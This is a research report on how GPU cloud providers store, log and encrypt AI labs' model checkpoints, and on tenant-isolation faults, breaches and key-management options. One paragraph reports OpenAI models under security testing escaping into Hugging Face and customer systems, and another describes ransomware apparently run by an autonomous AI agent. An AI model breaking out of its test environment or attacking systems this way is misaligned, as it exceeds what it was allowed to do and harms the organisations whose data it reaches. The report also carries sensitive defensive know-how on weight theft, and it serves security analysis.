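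Crusoe also uses VAST for its shared storage. Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Crusoe responsible for the whole storage system and doesn't divide the work between Crusoe and VAST. An older Crusoe list of outside firms that process certain customer data includes another storage company, Lightbits. The list doesn't specify whether Lightbits' engineers could read files or only received technical information about them.

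### Other tenants

By design, other tenants have no access to a lab's checkpoints. On Dedicated VAST, they don't share the lab's storage hardware either. Tenants do share hardware on Distributed File Storage, but only a volume's own cluster can reach it. CoreWeave also keeps each tenant's traffic in a separate virtual network. On some servers, a separate processor handles firewall rules, so a tenant who takes over the main operating system doesn't automatically control the firewall.

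Network separation has to be reliable because NFS permissions are weak on their own. Red Hat warns that if two users with the same ID can both connect to a file system, they can modify each other's files. User IDs are numbers, and many Linux systems give the first ordinary user the number 1000. If a network error let another tenant's machine connect to the lab's volume, the file permissions might not protect the files. Distributed File Storage also sends data between GPU servers and storage unencrypted, so a tenant who intercepted the traffic could read the checkpoint.

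The lab and the provider might both miss such a break-in. If reads were logged, a read through a stolen account would appear in the log. But a flaw that let a tenant bypass the permission check might also let it bypass the logging. CoreWeave is responsible for network monitoring on Dedicated VAST, so the lab would depend on CoreWeave to notice and report unexpected connections.

### People in the data centre

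The provider's technicians have to enter the data centre to replace drives and servers. CoreWeave checks employees' biometrics at the door, requires a manager to approve a business reason for access, and keeps the hardware in locked cabinets with cameras nearby. Visitors need photo identification, a background check and a staff escort. Some of CoreWeave's sites belong to colocation providers, companies that rent out space in data centres, so those companies' staff may also work in the building. CoreWeave requires them to follow the same general security frameworks as it does.

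Someone who steals a single drive from CoreWeave's object store is unlikely to get a whole checkpoint, because the store splits each object into fragments and spreads them over several servers. Encryption also protects the data on the drive. A technician who can plug a device into a running server is a greater danger, because the server may have decrypted data in memory. OpenAI's contract makes CoreWeave responsible for on-site repairs ("smart hands" work), but the clause mentions computing and networking equipment, not storage.

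CoreWeave and VAST monitor the hardware, so a missing drive would probably set off an alarm, though it might look like an ordinary failure at first. Cameras and door records could help identify who took it. Nebius keeps similar records at its data centres, including the purpose of each visit, the visitor's host and whether the visitor is an employee, contractor, vendor or guest. The lab would see little of this, so it would have to rely on the provider to report an intrusion. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI requires such reports.

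### Logs of reads

On Dedicated VAST, a customer can log every file read, as well as writes, deletions, logins and changes to the system's configuration. Logging is off by default, and CoreWeave neither sets it up nor keeps the logs, so a lab that doesn't turn it on will have no record to consult after a theft. Customers can choose where the logs are sent, and a lab should keep a copy elsewhere because an administrator who can configure logging can also stop it.

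The log covers file and S3 requests, so it would show reads by the lab's own accounts. It would probably also show reads by a CoreWeave or VAST engineer who used one of the normal protocols. Reads made directly on the storage servers, without a file or S3 request, could well be missing, and CoreWeave doesn't state whether the log includes them.

For CoreWeave's object store, logging was still in limited availability in October 2026. CoreWeave's *Audit logging for AI Object Storage* describes how a customer gets it:

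1. The customer asks CoreWeave's support team for the feature, and CoreWeave creates a bucket for the logs.
2. The customer gives CoreWeave's logging account permission to write to that bucket and tells CoreWeave.
3. CoreWeave finishes enabling the feature.
4. The customer chooses which events to record.

If a customer turns on logging for its whole organisation, CoreWeave records reads and writes only in buckets that the customer creates afterwards. Existing buckets keep their old settings, so a lab halfway through a training run would have to turn on logging separately for the bucket with its checkpoints. CoreWeave says that logging bucket by bucket can save money, because busy buckets produce large logs and customers pay to store them.

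Each entry in the object store's log records the account and key that made the request, the object's name, the time and the machine's address. This is enough to detect an unfamiliar machine downloading weights, but perhaps not in time to stop it. CoreWeave saves events in batches, at least every 15 minutes. A trillion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up 2 TB, which a thief with a 100-gigabit connection could copy in under three minutes. The log covers "authenticated" requests, and CoreWeave again doesn't say whether these include reads by its own administrators. CoreWeave's description of Distributed File Storage doesn't mention a log of reads.

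Nebius has similar limits. Its object store always records administrative actions such as creating a bucket, but by default it doesn't record reads and writes of objects, according to Nebius' *Logs in Object Storage*. Logging for reads and writes is in preview, so customers have to contact support before using it. They can then record everything or only actions that change objects. The second option takes less storage but leaves out downloads, so it would miss the theft of a checkpoint. Nebius also limits how quickly it records events and drops any above the limit, so the log could be incomplete when a large training job reads many objects at once.

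Nebius does not list its shared file systems separately among the services that its audit logs cover. It does list its computing service, and the logs for that service may record when someone creates or deletes a file system. Even then, they would not record who opened a checkpoint.

### Staff access at other providers

A log of reads is mainly useful for watching the lab's own accounts. To control access by the provider's staff, a lab would want to know when they access its data and be able to refuse. Four other providers' documents show how common these features are: Nebius' *Data Processing Agreement* of September 2026, Crusoe's responsibility model, Oracle's *Securing File Storage with Lustre* (Lustre is a widely used parallel file system) and Google Cloud's account of staff access. "Not stated" in the table means that the provider's documents discussed here don't address the point.

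| Provider | Rule for staff access | Can the customer refuse? | Can the customer see staff access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Only for "critical operations" | Not stated for ordinary customers | Not stated |
| Nebius | Only if necessary, with internal approval | Not stated | Not stated |
| Crusoe | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Oracle | Oracle controls its operators' access | For some products, but Lustre is not among those listed | For some products, but Lustre is not among those listed |
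| Google Cloud | No access by default; temporary access for a valid reason | Yes, with Access Approval | Yes, with Access Transparency |

Nebius describes a fuller process for controlling access than CoreWeave does. It reviews each request to confirm that access is necessary, separates duties so that one person doesn't control everything, and logs administrative activity. Customers may also send an independent auditor once a year at their own expense. But Nebius wrote these rules to protect personal data, and model weights don't clearly count as personal data. The same systems presumably store both, so the controls may protect the weights in practice even if the agreement doesn't require it.

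Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, offers Operator Access Control, which lets a customer approve, reject or revoke an Oracle engineer's request for access (*Managing Access Requests with Operator Access Control*). Oracle's administration guide lists actions for Exadata, its specialised database hardware, and for Compute Cloud@Customer, a product that runs in the customer's own building, but none for Lustre or object storage. A bank with a database on Exadata may therefore have more control over Oracle's staff than an AI lab has over the people who maintain its checkpoint storage, unless the lab has negotiated something similar.

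Google Cloud goes furthest in restricting staff access to customer data. Its staff have no access by default and need an active business reason to get it, most often a support request from the customer. Google Cloud says it is extremely difficult for any employee to access customer data without another person's involvement, which would make theft by a single insider harder. It also logs staff access and automatically checks the logs for signs of a threat.

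Google Cloud customers can also use Access Transparency, which logs in near real time when Google's administrators deliberately access their data, and Access Approval, which lets them approve or refuse a request beforehand. Google Cloud's separate *Supported services* pages for the two features both list its managed version of Lustre. The Japanese edition of the Access Approval page also lists Cloud Storage, Google Cloud's object store. Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity from Google, but it isn't known whether Anthropic uses either feature.

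Both of these features are off by default, according to iCompaas, a compliance company. It also reports that Access Approval requires one of Google Cloud's higher support plans and that waiting for approval can delay support. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, the logs leave out access that Google is legally barred from disclosing, which might include access under some government demands. They also omit access that the customer granted to Google's staff through its own permission settings, and queries that don't target a particular customer's data. The customer has to trust that the logs are otherwise complete, although outside auditors regularly examine Google's products.

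Some providers disclose more in private. CoreWeave offers detailed compliance reports on request. Nebius offered its policy on access to user data to customers who signed a non-disclosure agreement, according to an older page, *Data requests*. A frontier lab could probably get such documents before signing a large contract, and it may know far more than the public does about who can read its checkpoints.

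## What have security tests and incidents at GPU clouds shown?

Tests in 2026 found several GPU clouds that had failed to keep customers out of each other's data, and some of the faults were in storage. In October 2026, criminals accessed customers' partly trained models at Fireworks AI, a company that rents machines from an outside cloud. No theft of a frontier lab's weights from a GPU cloud appears to have been publicly confirmed, but one could easily go unnoticed or unreported.

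### Storage, monitoring and login keys

The most detailed public evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, which rates GPU clouds. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters at 25 providers. They compared the installed software with lists of known flaws and checked how each provider had set up its network, storage and monitoring. They also interviewed providers and customers about design decisions that a tester can't see from inside a rented cluster. All the flaws they used were public, some for more than three years, so an attacker with an unpublished flaw could presumably have got further.

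Two of the findings concern storage. Some storage servers did not correctly enforce permissions on volumes, the separate areas into which a provider divides its storage. Customers could also reach some storage over the provider's underlying network, although each customer should have had access only to its own virtual network.

Either fault could be serious for checkpoints, because basic NFS relies mostly on the network to keep other tenants out. But Nanos and colleagues list both faults as ways to see other tenants' metadata, which is information about files or machines, not the contents of files. They don't report opening anyone's stored files or say how many providers had either fault.

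Another fault was in the dashboard that a provider gave the testers to monitor their cluster's activity, which also showed another customer's machine. After reporting this, the testers found that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements, and that only the display hid the other tenants' data. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

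The key gave access to monitoring data, including the size of each directory, project names and GPU activity, but not to stored files. A directory that grows by several terabytes every hour probably contains checkpoints, so an attacker could use such a key to work out where a lab keeps them.

On one cluster, the provider had a login key that gave it root access to every server without a password. Someone who stole that key could have copied checkpoints from the servers' local disks and probably from any shared file system the servers were using. The provider confirmed that it had the key, but told the testers that it had prepared the cluster in a rush and had not finished commissioning it, so its normal clusters may be different.

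Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports unauthorised activity from 4 to 20 October 2026 on Brev, NVIDIA's cloud platform for developers. The intruders may have obtained login keys that Brev had set up on customers' machines. NVIDIA replaced the keys and found no evidence of misuse.

### Other gaps between tenants

The servers in a GPU cluster exchange data over a fast private network, which several customers may share. At two providers, the testers could see other customers' machines on this network. At one they found 532 machine names and connection points, and some of the names identified customers. At the other they found 80 machines, although their own cluster had only four. They didn't try to get into any of these machines.

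The test that found the 532 names seems to date from November 2025. The provider said it had fixed the fault by the end of that year. Its marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or reword the finding because it could damage the brand. SemiAnalysis kept it, but the episode suggests customers can't count on providers to publicise their own faults.

The most serious result came from a provider whose tenants shared servers. The testers ran their own code inside the environment of a second test tenant, which the provider had set up at their request. Preparing the attack took them an afternoon. All the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, and each server had a management service that anyone on the internet could reach. One of the real tenants was a well-known company that runs models for others.

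The provider was using vCluster's software, which gives each tenant its own control system. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) confirms that the provider had not followed the company's instructions when setting up the software. vCluster helped the provider move to a safer design before SemiAnalysis published its findings. According to Nanos and colleagues, the move took repeated reminders over several months.

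At several providers, the testers also broke out of a container, a lightweight partition between programs on the same server. They used a flaw that NVIDIA had already fixed but the providers hadn't patched. This gave them root on the virtual machine around the container, but they didn't go on to attack the virtual machine itself.

On at least one server, the testers found a connection from the customer's side to the separate processor that handles firewall rules and keeps tenants' networks apart. An attacker could try to use it to change the network rules. The changes could survive when the provider wipes the server for its next customer, because the processor has its own software. SemiAnalysis had checked only a handful of providers for this fault.

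Many of these problems result from slow maintenance. Only a handful of the neoclouds tracked security announcements automatically, while the rest mostly installed fixes once a month or less often. Large providers had gaps too. Microsoft's Azure, which is in SemiAnalysis's second-highest rating tier, ran an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum version. Together was the only neocloud the testers knew of that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

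### How much this applies to frontier labs

Nanos and colleagues don't name most of the providers, so readers can't tell whether any of the faulty systems held a frontier lab's checkpoints. They also don't say how many providers had each fault, which makes it hard to check the claim in their title that "most" neoclouds are bad at security.

The providers lent the clusters for testing and could have prepared them carefully, so ordinary customers may get less secure ones. But a temporary cluster may get less attention than one for a customer paying billions of dollars.

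The providers have since fixed the faults, according to Nanos and colleagues, who either checked the repairs themselves or received written confirmation. But a provider that makes such mistakes can make them again on its next cluster.

Frontier labs also buy on different terms, usually renting bare-metal servers. The table's last column is an inference about whether each fault could still affect such a lab.

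| Fault | Providers with the fault | Could it affect a lab on bare metal? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage permissions not enforced | No count given | Yes, if it uses the provider's shared storage |
| Storage reachable on the wrong network | No count given | Yes, if other tenants can reach the same network |
| Monitoring key for all tenants | One | Yes, if the provider monitors its machines |
| Provider's root key for every server | One | Only if the lab leaves the provider's key on its servers |
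| Other tenants visible on the private network | Two | Yes, unless it has the network to itself |
| Escape from a container | Several | Unlikely, because other tenants don't run containers on its servers |
| Access to the network processor | At least one | Yes, because bare-metal customers have root |
| Code run in another tenant's environment | One | Unlikely, because the attack relied on shared servers |

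Bare metal therefore removes some of the worst risks on the servers but does much less to protect storage run by the provider. Even a customer that rents a whole data centre can't ignore the separation between tenants, according to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*. This is presumably because the provider's wider network and management systems still connect that site to others.

### Is AI making these flaws easier to find?

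In August 2026, Nanos and colleagues found no clear jump in published software flaws in most of the figures they examined, even though AI models have become good at finding such flaws. Quarterly counts of flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver and four other programs that GPU clusters commonly use did not rise noticeably. The results for Linux were mixed and not statistically significant.

There were two exceptions. Members of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations a powerful model to help them secure their software, reported significantly more flaws than a comparison group. Flaws in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software also increased, although the authors think the more likely cause is that people now use and change that software more. They also warn that they ran so many tests that some were likely to give a positive result by chance.

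The number of published flaws may also be a poor measure of the danger. The people who check reports of flaws are struggling to keep up, so flaws may be published long after they are discovered. And an attacker doesn't need a new flaw if a provider is running two-year-old software. The testers used AI models to help turn published descriptions of old flaws into working demonstrations, though several models refused some requests.

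The situation may have changed since August. On 30 November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Monday* that the number of published flaws was rising and that neoclouds and inference providers had become targets.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

One of those targets was Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Its breaches in October 2026 are the closest known case to checkpoint theft from a GPU cloud. In the first breach, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, attackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. The second began at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Attackers broke into that provider on 23 October. The next day they used it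 to reach Fireworks' machines, where they ran a job that exposed more customer data.

Attackers who breached Fireworks AI reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a small number of accounts, according to the company. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the models as unfinished weights, which probably means checkpoints. It isn't clear whether the attackers got them through the cloud provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) connects the models to the first breach, but 杨 lists them among the losses from both. It also isn't clear whose models they were or how capable they were.

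Cursor, which trained its Composer 2 model with Fireworks' help, was among the customers affected. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to a storage bucket with records of coding agents' work. The records contained further credentials. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the attackers used one to put a malicious copy of a popular coding tool in Cursor's online marketplace on 29 October, exposing up to 5,000 developers. The bucket isn't known to have held weights. But Cursor also used a shared bucket to send Composer 2's weights between clusters, and a lab that does this has to give every partner involved some access.

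This type of theft can be hard to notice. Uber's alerts never went off when the attackers used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data that Uber kept in a cloud environment for Fireworks.

The attackers may not have been looking for weights. Fireworks attributes the first breach to a criminal group that wanted money, and links its breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. This theft is attractive because the victim pays for the computing and the criminals don't need their own GPUs.

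AI systems can also break in without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security tests got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. The models also reached customers' environments at other AI infrastructure services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

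### Ransomware aimed at checkpoints

At least one attacker has deliberately targeted checkpoint files. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes ENCFORGE, a ransomware program that the security company Sysdig discovered in July 2026. ENCFORGE looks for about 180 types of file to encrypt, including common formats for checkpoints, finished weights and training data. Its instructions also explain how to add more types, using files for customised AI models as the example.

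Sysdig saw the program on one exposed server, not at a GPU cloud. The server ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and had a well-known flaw. Sysdig believes the attacker was an AI agent working largely on its own. The attacker may have been attacking a decoy, because Clark mentions text planted for it to find. But it had labelled the server as a Google Cloud target in what looked like a larger campaign, so there may have been real victims elsewhere.

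Sysdig found no evidence that the attacker copied any files, and ENCFORGE cannot send files anywhere. The case is therefore evidence of attempted destruction, not theft, but a thief could use the same list of file types to find weights on a large file system.

Frontier labs also risk having their checkpoints destroyed. Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's customised model costs $75,000 to $500,000, and a frontier training run costs far more. If ransomware reached the file system used by such a run, it could encrypt every checkpoint there, and the lab would have to restart from whatever it had stored elsewhere. Keeping a second copy at another site is a good defence against this, but that copy could also be stolen.

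### Earlier leaks, and the lack of a confirmed theft

Customers can expose their own storage without any attack on the provider. In 2023, the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of private data. They had published a link to some open-source models in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but the link gave access to the whole storage account. The account included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Anyone with the link could also change or delete files, so an attacker could have tampered with the models that others were downloading.

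Model weights have leaked before. NovelAI, which offers AI image generation, reported a break-in in October 2022, and copies of its models appeared online. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone soon posted them publicly. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came from people outside the companies who had legitimate access to the weights, not from a break-in at a cloud provider.

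No lab appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights, from a GPU cloud or anywhere else. This is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen and released such a model, because many people would notice, but much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen one and kept it private. A theft leaves the lab's own copy in place, and the lab may not have a log of who read the files. The intruders at Brev were active for 16 days. A provider or lab that discovered a theft might also keep it quiet.

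There may also have been few attempts to steal weights so far. Criminals can make money from stolen access to a model, and rival developers can train on its outputs. TheWhiteBox reports that the US government accuses the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing the latter with Claude. A foreign intelligence service would have more use for the weights, and would have good reason to hide that it had them.

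## Who holds the encryption keys, and what does each arrangement protect against?

By default, the GPU cloud or its storage vendor holds the encryption keys, and the storage system decrypts a checkpoint for any request that passes its permission check. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but does little against an administrator or an intruder who controls the storage software. Labs can often supply their own keys, which helps to varying degrees. Only client-side encryption, in which the lab's machines encrypt a checkpoint before sending it, prevents the storage system from ever reading the weights.

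### How storage encryption works

Storage systems usually encrypt data with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Anyone who has this data key and the encrypted files can read them, so it would be unwise to leave the key on the same disks. The system therefore encrypts the data key with a second key, the key-encryption key, and stores only the result, known as a wrapped key:

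stored data = AES(data key, checkpoint)

wrapped key = AES(key-encryption key, data key)

To read the checkpoint, the system unwraps the data key and then decrypts the data with it. Engineers call this envelope encryption. Some systems wrap the data key with RSA instead of AES. RSA is a public-key algorithm, so it encrypts with one key and decrypts with another.

The key-encryption key usually stays in a separate key manager, which can be a program or a tamper-resistant device. MinIO's *Enable Server Side Encryption* describes object-store software that gets a new data key for each object and stores an encrypted copy of that key with the object. Whenever someone reads the object, the software sends the encrypted key to the key manager for decryption. Whoever controls the key manager can therefore cut off access to everything in the store. But an intruder who has taken over a storage server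 can send the key manager the same requests as the software.

Having two keys also makes the outer one easy to change, because the system only has to rewrap a data key of a few dozen bytes. Changing the data key itself means rewriting the data, which is about 30 PB for the trillion-weight model's hourly checkpoints.

VAST Data documents how its software, which CoreWeave uses for its file systems, handles each write:

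1. A VAST server receives the data from the GPU server and holds it in memory.
2. It splits the data into 512-byte chunks, encrypts them and adds a header that identifies the key.
3. It writes the chunks to fast storage on several devices and confirms to the GPU server that the data is safe.
4. Later, it reads the chunks back, decrypts them and makes them smaller by looking for similarities with other data.
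5. It encrypts the smaller version with the same key and writes it to cheaper flash drives.

The storage server decrypts a checkpoint file whenever someone reads it. The plaintext is therefore in the storage system's memory at least twice after each save, and once more each time a job loads the checkpoint. It is also in the GPU servers' memory, and it crosses the network between them and the storage system if that connection isn't separately encrypted.

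VAST makes the keys hard to extract. No command outputs them, the operating system never moves the memory that holds them to disk, and VAST has disabled the debugging tools that could read that memory. But an attacker who can get the software to decrypt a file doesn't need the key. VAST's encryption library is certified under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for such software, but at Level 1, the lowest of four, which does not require special protection against physical tampering.

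### Six arrangements compared

The table shows whether each arrangement would stop five ways of getting at a stored checkpoint, assuming the lab has set it up correctly and nobody has compromised the GPU servers. The answers are inferences from how the systems work, not test results.

| Arrangement | Stolen disk | Another tenant | Storage administrator | Compromised storage server | Legal order to the provider |
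|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key for a shared cluster | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A key per tenant | Yes | Only for some faults | No | No | No |
| Customer-managed key in the provider's key service | Yes | Only for some faults | Only once the lab disables the key | Only once the lab disables the key | Probably not |
| External key service run by the lab | Yes | Only for some faults | Only once the lab withdraws the key | Only once the lab withdraws the key | Only once the lab withdraws the key |
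| Key sent with each request (SSE-C) | Yes | Yes | Only between requests | Only between requests | Only between requests |
| Client-side encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six protect against a stolen disk, as long as the key isn't on it. That protection is less certain when the cluster manages its own keys, because it has to keep a lasting copy of them to restart after a power cut. VAST's encryption guides don't explain where that copy is. A thief who took whole servers might get both the data and the keys.

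When tenants on a shared cluster share one encryption key, encryption doesn't separate them. If the permission check fails, the system decrypts the lab's files for the wrong customer. Providers have a financial reason to accept this risk. According to VAST Data's guide for cloud providers, VAST's software saves space by finding similar data, but only among data encrypted with the same key, so giving each tenant a separate key reduces the savings.

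Giving each tenant its own key limits the damage if one key leaks. It also helps if the provider gives a used drive to another customer without wiping it. It probably would not help with the storage faults that SemiAnalysis found, because a VAST server picks the right key from the header on each chunk, so a request that wrongly gets past the permission check would still return plaintext.

A customer-managed key is a key-encryption key that the lab creates in the provider's key service. The lab decides which other services may use the key. For a Lustre file system on Google Cloud, the lab has to let Google's Lustre service encrypt and decrypt with the key, according to Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys for Managed Lustre*. As long as the lab allows this, the file system works normally, and the key doesn't stop attacks made through it. The lab does gain a record of when the key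 was in use and a way to shut the file system down.

Disabling the encryption key is too slow to interrupt a theft, because a thief with a fast connection needs only a few minutes to copy the weights. On Azure, reads and writes generally start to fail an hour after the customer disables the key, according to Microsoft's description of disk encryption. Google Cloud suspends a Lustre file system within a few minutes, but the file system's servers can take up to 30 minutes to shut down. Disabling the key would also stop the training run, so the lab would first need to be fairly sure that something was wrong.

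An external key service offers more protection because the provider doesn't run the key manager. VAST's software works with six such products, including Thales CipherTrust and HashiCorp Vault. But the storage servers still hold the data keys in memory while they run. They fetch the keys when the service starts or a different server takes over as leader, not for each read, so the key manager's records would not show who opened a checkpoint.

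Labs that share a VAST cluster may not be able to use their own key manager. VAST's general account of encryption describes a separate key manager for each tenant, but its guide for cloud providers lists this as a future feature, expected in version 5.6 or later. For now, according to the guide, each cluster can have only one external key manager, and only the cluster's administrator, normally the provider, can set it up.

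If a court or government orders the provider to hand over a checkpoint, the result depends on whether the provider can decrypt it. A lab with an external key service could withdraw the key if its contract guarantees it advance notice, as OpenAI's with CoreWeave does, although withdrawing the key might be illegal. With client-side encryption, the provider has only encrypted data to hand over, so the authorities would have to go to the lab.

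OpenStack's *Object Encryption*, the manual for a widely used open-source object store, states that server-side encryption protects data if a drive leaves the cluster, but that only client-side encryption protects it for its whole lifetime. With client-side encryption, the lab has to run its own key system, and the storage can no longer save space by removing duplicate data, because encrypted data looks random. The provider can still see each file's size and when the lab saves it.

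Client-side encryption also fails if the provider can access the machines that do the encrypting. This is mainly a risk in managed services, where the provider's software may have root access to the GPU servers and could read the weights or the key from memory. No form of encryption prevents an attacker from deleting checkpoints or encrypting them again for ransom.

### CoreWeave's file systems

For Distributed File Storage, CoreWeave's shared file system (first row of the table), CoreWeave says VAST automatically generates the keys and applies them "at the cluster level". Customers can't supply, change or disable a key. CoreWeave also says operators can't access the keys, and VAST's account of how it protects them in memory supports this. However, an operator who can change permissions can read the data without the keys.

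Each Dedicated VAST cluster has its own encryption keys and only one customer, so each customer effectively has its own keys. CoreWeave's policy is to leave key management to VAST, but VAST's software also supports one external key manager per cluster, which is enough for a single customer. A frontier lab could reasonably ask to use an external key manager, and may already be doing so.

Every VAST cluster has a default tenant whose data never uses external keys, according to VAST Data's *Managing Encryption Groups and Keys*. A lab that got external keys would have to create another tenant for its checkpoints or put them in what VAST calls an encrypted path, a directory with its own keys. It couldn't move an existing tenant to different keys later. VAST Data's *Overview of Encryption of Data at Rest* says that encryption is off by default in VAST's software. CoreWeave turns it on for both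 of its VAST products, but a lab that installs VAST on its own bare-metal servers has to turn it on itself.

### Where SSE-C encryption takes place

CoreWeave's object store encrypts objects with AES-256 by default. It does not encrypt bucket names, object names or tags, so the names and tags shouldn't reveal anything about the model. Since August 2025, it has also supported server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C).

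To use server-side encryption with customer keys (SSE-C), the lab generates a 256-bit key and includes it in the headers of each upload. CoreWeave encrypts the object with the key, then keeps only a digest of the key, a short fingerprint that can't feasibly be used to recover it. The lab must send the same key to read the object. SSE-C services normally delete the key from memory after each request. *Server-Side Encryption with Customer-Managed Keys (SSE-C) on cloud environment* explains this for the cloud run by EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite agency.

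When it launched the feature, CoreWeave (2025) said it would ensure that keys "never leave your control". That is misleading, because the key goes to CoreWeave's software with every request. It is less clear which machine that software runs on. Inside a cluster, requests can go through the Local Object Transport Accelerator (LOTA), the caching program that CoreWeave installs on every server, and CoreWeave's accounts of LOTA conflict:

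- CoreWeave's *About LOTA*, apparently the oldest, says that LOTA stores decrypted copies of SSE-C objects on the GPU servers.
- The guide to SSE-C says that objects stay encrypted in the cache.
- CoreWeave's *Local Object Transport Accelerator (LOTA)*, a newer version of the first page, no longer mentions decrypted copies of SSE-C objects but still warns that a server's administrators can access decrypted data.
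- CoreWeave's overview of the object store, last changed in October 2026, says that LOTA encrypts and decrypts SSE-C data "directly on the client machine", so that even root can't read the cached copy without the key.

Where encryption happens most likely depends on the route a request takes. Requests from outside a CoreWeave cluster go to the store's main address and don't pass through LOTA, so CoreWeave's servers must do the encryption. For requests from inside the cluster that use LOTA, the GPU server probably does it, as the October overview states. CoreWeave seems to have either changed LOTA or corrected its description since publishing the oldest page. Uploads are the least certain case, because LOTA forwards them to CoreWeave's gateway and caches only reads.

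The program that handles the key and the plaintext runs on the client machine, but it belongs to CoreWeave, which can update it, so this is not client-side encryption. Someone with root access can't decrypt a cached object that nobody is using, but could probably capture the key the next time a job asks for that object, or read the weights from the job's memory.

SSE-C is still an improvement over the default. Someone who stole an access key, like the one that exposed Cursor's storage bucket in October, would also need the encryption key to read a checkpoint. So would another tenant who got past the permission check. An administrator could read only checkpoints that the lab loaded or saved while the administrator was capturing keys. ByteDance's engineers rarely read old checkpoints, so if other labs are similar, most of a lab's collection could remain safe. The lab can limit the damage further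 by using a different key for each checkpoint.

SSE-C is more work for the lab, and if the lab loses a key, it loses the checkpoint. To change a key, it has to download each object and upload it again, according to CoreWeave's instructions. The instructions also show how to make a bucket reject any upload without SSE-C, so a misconfigured job can't save checkpoints under CoreWeave's default keys. They list environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) as one place to keep keys, but root on the training server can usually read those, so a dedicated key manager is safer.

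LOTA's cache still needs protection when a customer uses SSE-C, because other programs in the cluster can reach it over the network unless the customer blocks them. Each server contributes 1 TiB to the cache by default. CoreWeave recommends running only trusted programs in clusters that use LOTA. A job can add a "no-store" instruction to a read to keep the object out of the cache. CoreWeave offers this for testing, but it would also avoid leaving extra copies of a checkpoint on local disks.

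### Key options at other providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer managed versions of the Lustre parallel file system that give customers more control over keys than CoreWeave's standard file systems do. The Amazon entries come from AWS's *Encrypting data at rest*, and the Microsoft entries come from Microsoft's *Use customer-managed encryption keys with Azure Managed Lustre*.

| File system | Default keys | Can the customer use its own key? | Main restriction |
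|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave Distributed File Storage | Managed by VAST | No | None of the keys are under the customer's control |
| CoreWeave Dedicated VAST | Managed by VAST | Not in the standard product | Customers don't manage keys directly |
| Amazon FSx for Lustre | Managed by Amazon | Yes, a symmetric key in Amazon's key service | Only for persistent file systems, not temporary "scratch" ones |
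| Google Cloud Managed Lustre | Managed by Google | Yes, in software, in a hardware device or in an external key manager | A new key version doesn't re-encrypt existing data |
| Azure Managed Lustre | Managed by Microsoft | Yes, a 2048-bit RSA key in Microsoft's key service | The customer must choose this when creating the file system |

Amazon manages the encryption keys for its scratch file systems, which are meant for temporary data. An AI lab that considers its frequent checkpoints temporary could easily store them there without realizing that it can't cut off access by disabling a key of its own.

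Google's is the only one of the five that supports an external key manager as a standard feature. Google Cloud added customer-managed keys to the product on 29 January 2026, according to its release notes. With an external key, training depends on the lab's key manager. If Google can't reach the key for more than an hour, it suspends the file system, and it may not be able to restore one that has been suspended for more than four months. If a lab suspects that a key has leaked, it would have to copy its checkpoints to a new file system, because creating a new key version leaves existing checkpoints encrypted under the old one.

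These options matter to the largest labs because Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft. But it isn't known whether either lab keeps checkpoints on these Lustre services or manages its own keys there.

VAST's limit of one external key manager per cluster presumably also applies to customers of Crusoe, whose shared storage runs on the same software.

Quobyte's *One Cluster, Many Worlds* describes a parallel file system in which each tenant manages its own keys for end-to-end encryption, so that even the cluster's top-level administrator can't read the data. It lists model weights as an intended use. Quobyte is describing its own product and gives no test results, but if the description is accurate, providers could let a lab share storage hardware with other tenants and still keep its keys to itself.

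### Encryption between the GPU servers and the storage

A checkpoint on its way to storage needs encryption in transit, because encryption at rest protects only stored data. In encryption in transit, the two ends of a connection agree on a temporary key. The most common method is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web traffic.

CoreWeave states that Distributed File Storage doesn't support encryption in transit, so a lab has to encrypt checkpoints before saving them if it wants to protect them on the network. If it doesn't, saving a trillion-parameter model at Meta's rate of about 43 checkpoints a day would send about 600 TB of readable data over the network daily. CoreWeave's separate virtual networks may well stop an ordinary tenant from reading this traffic, but not someone who controls a network switch.

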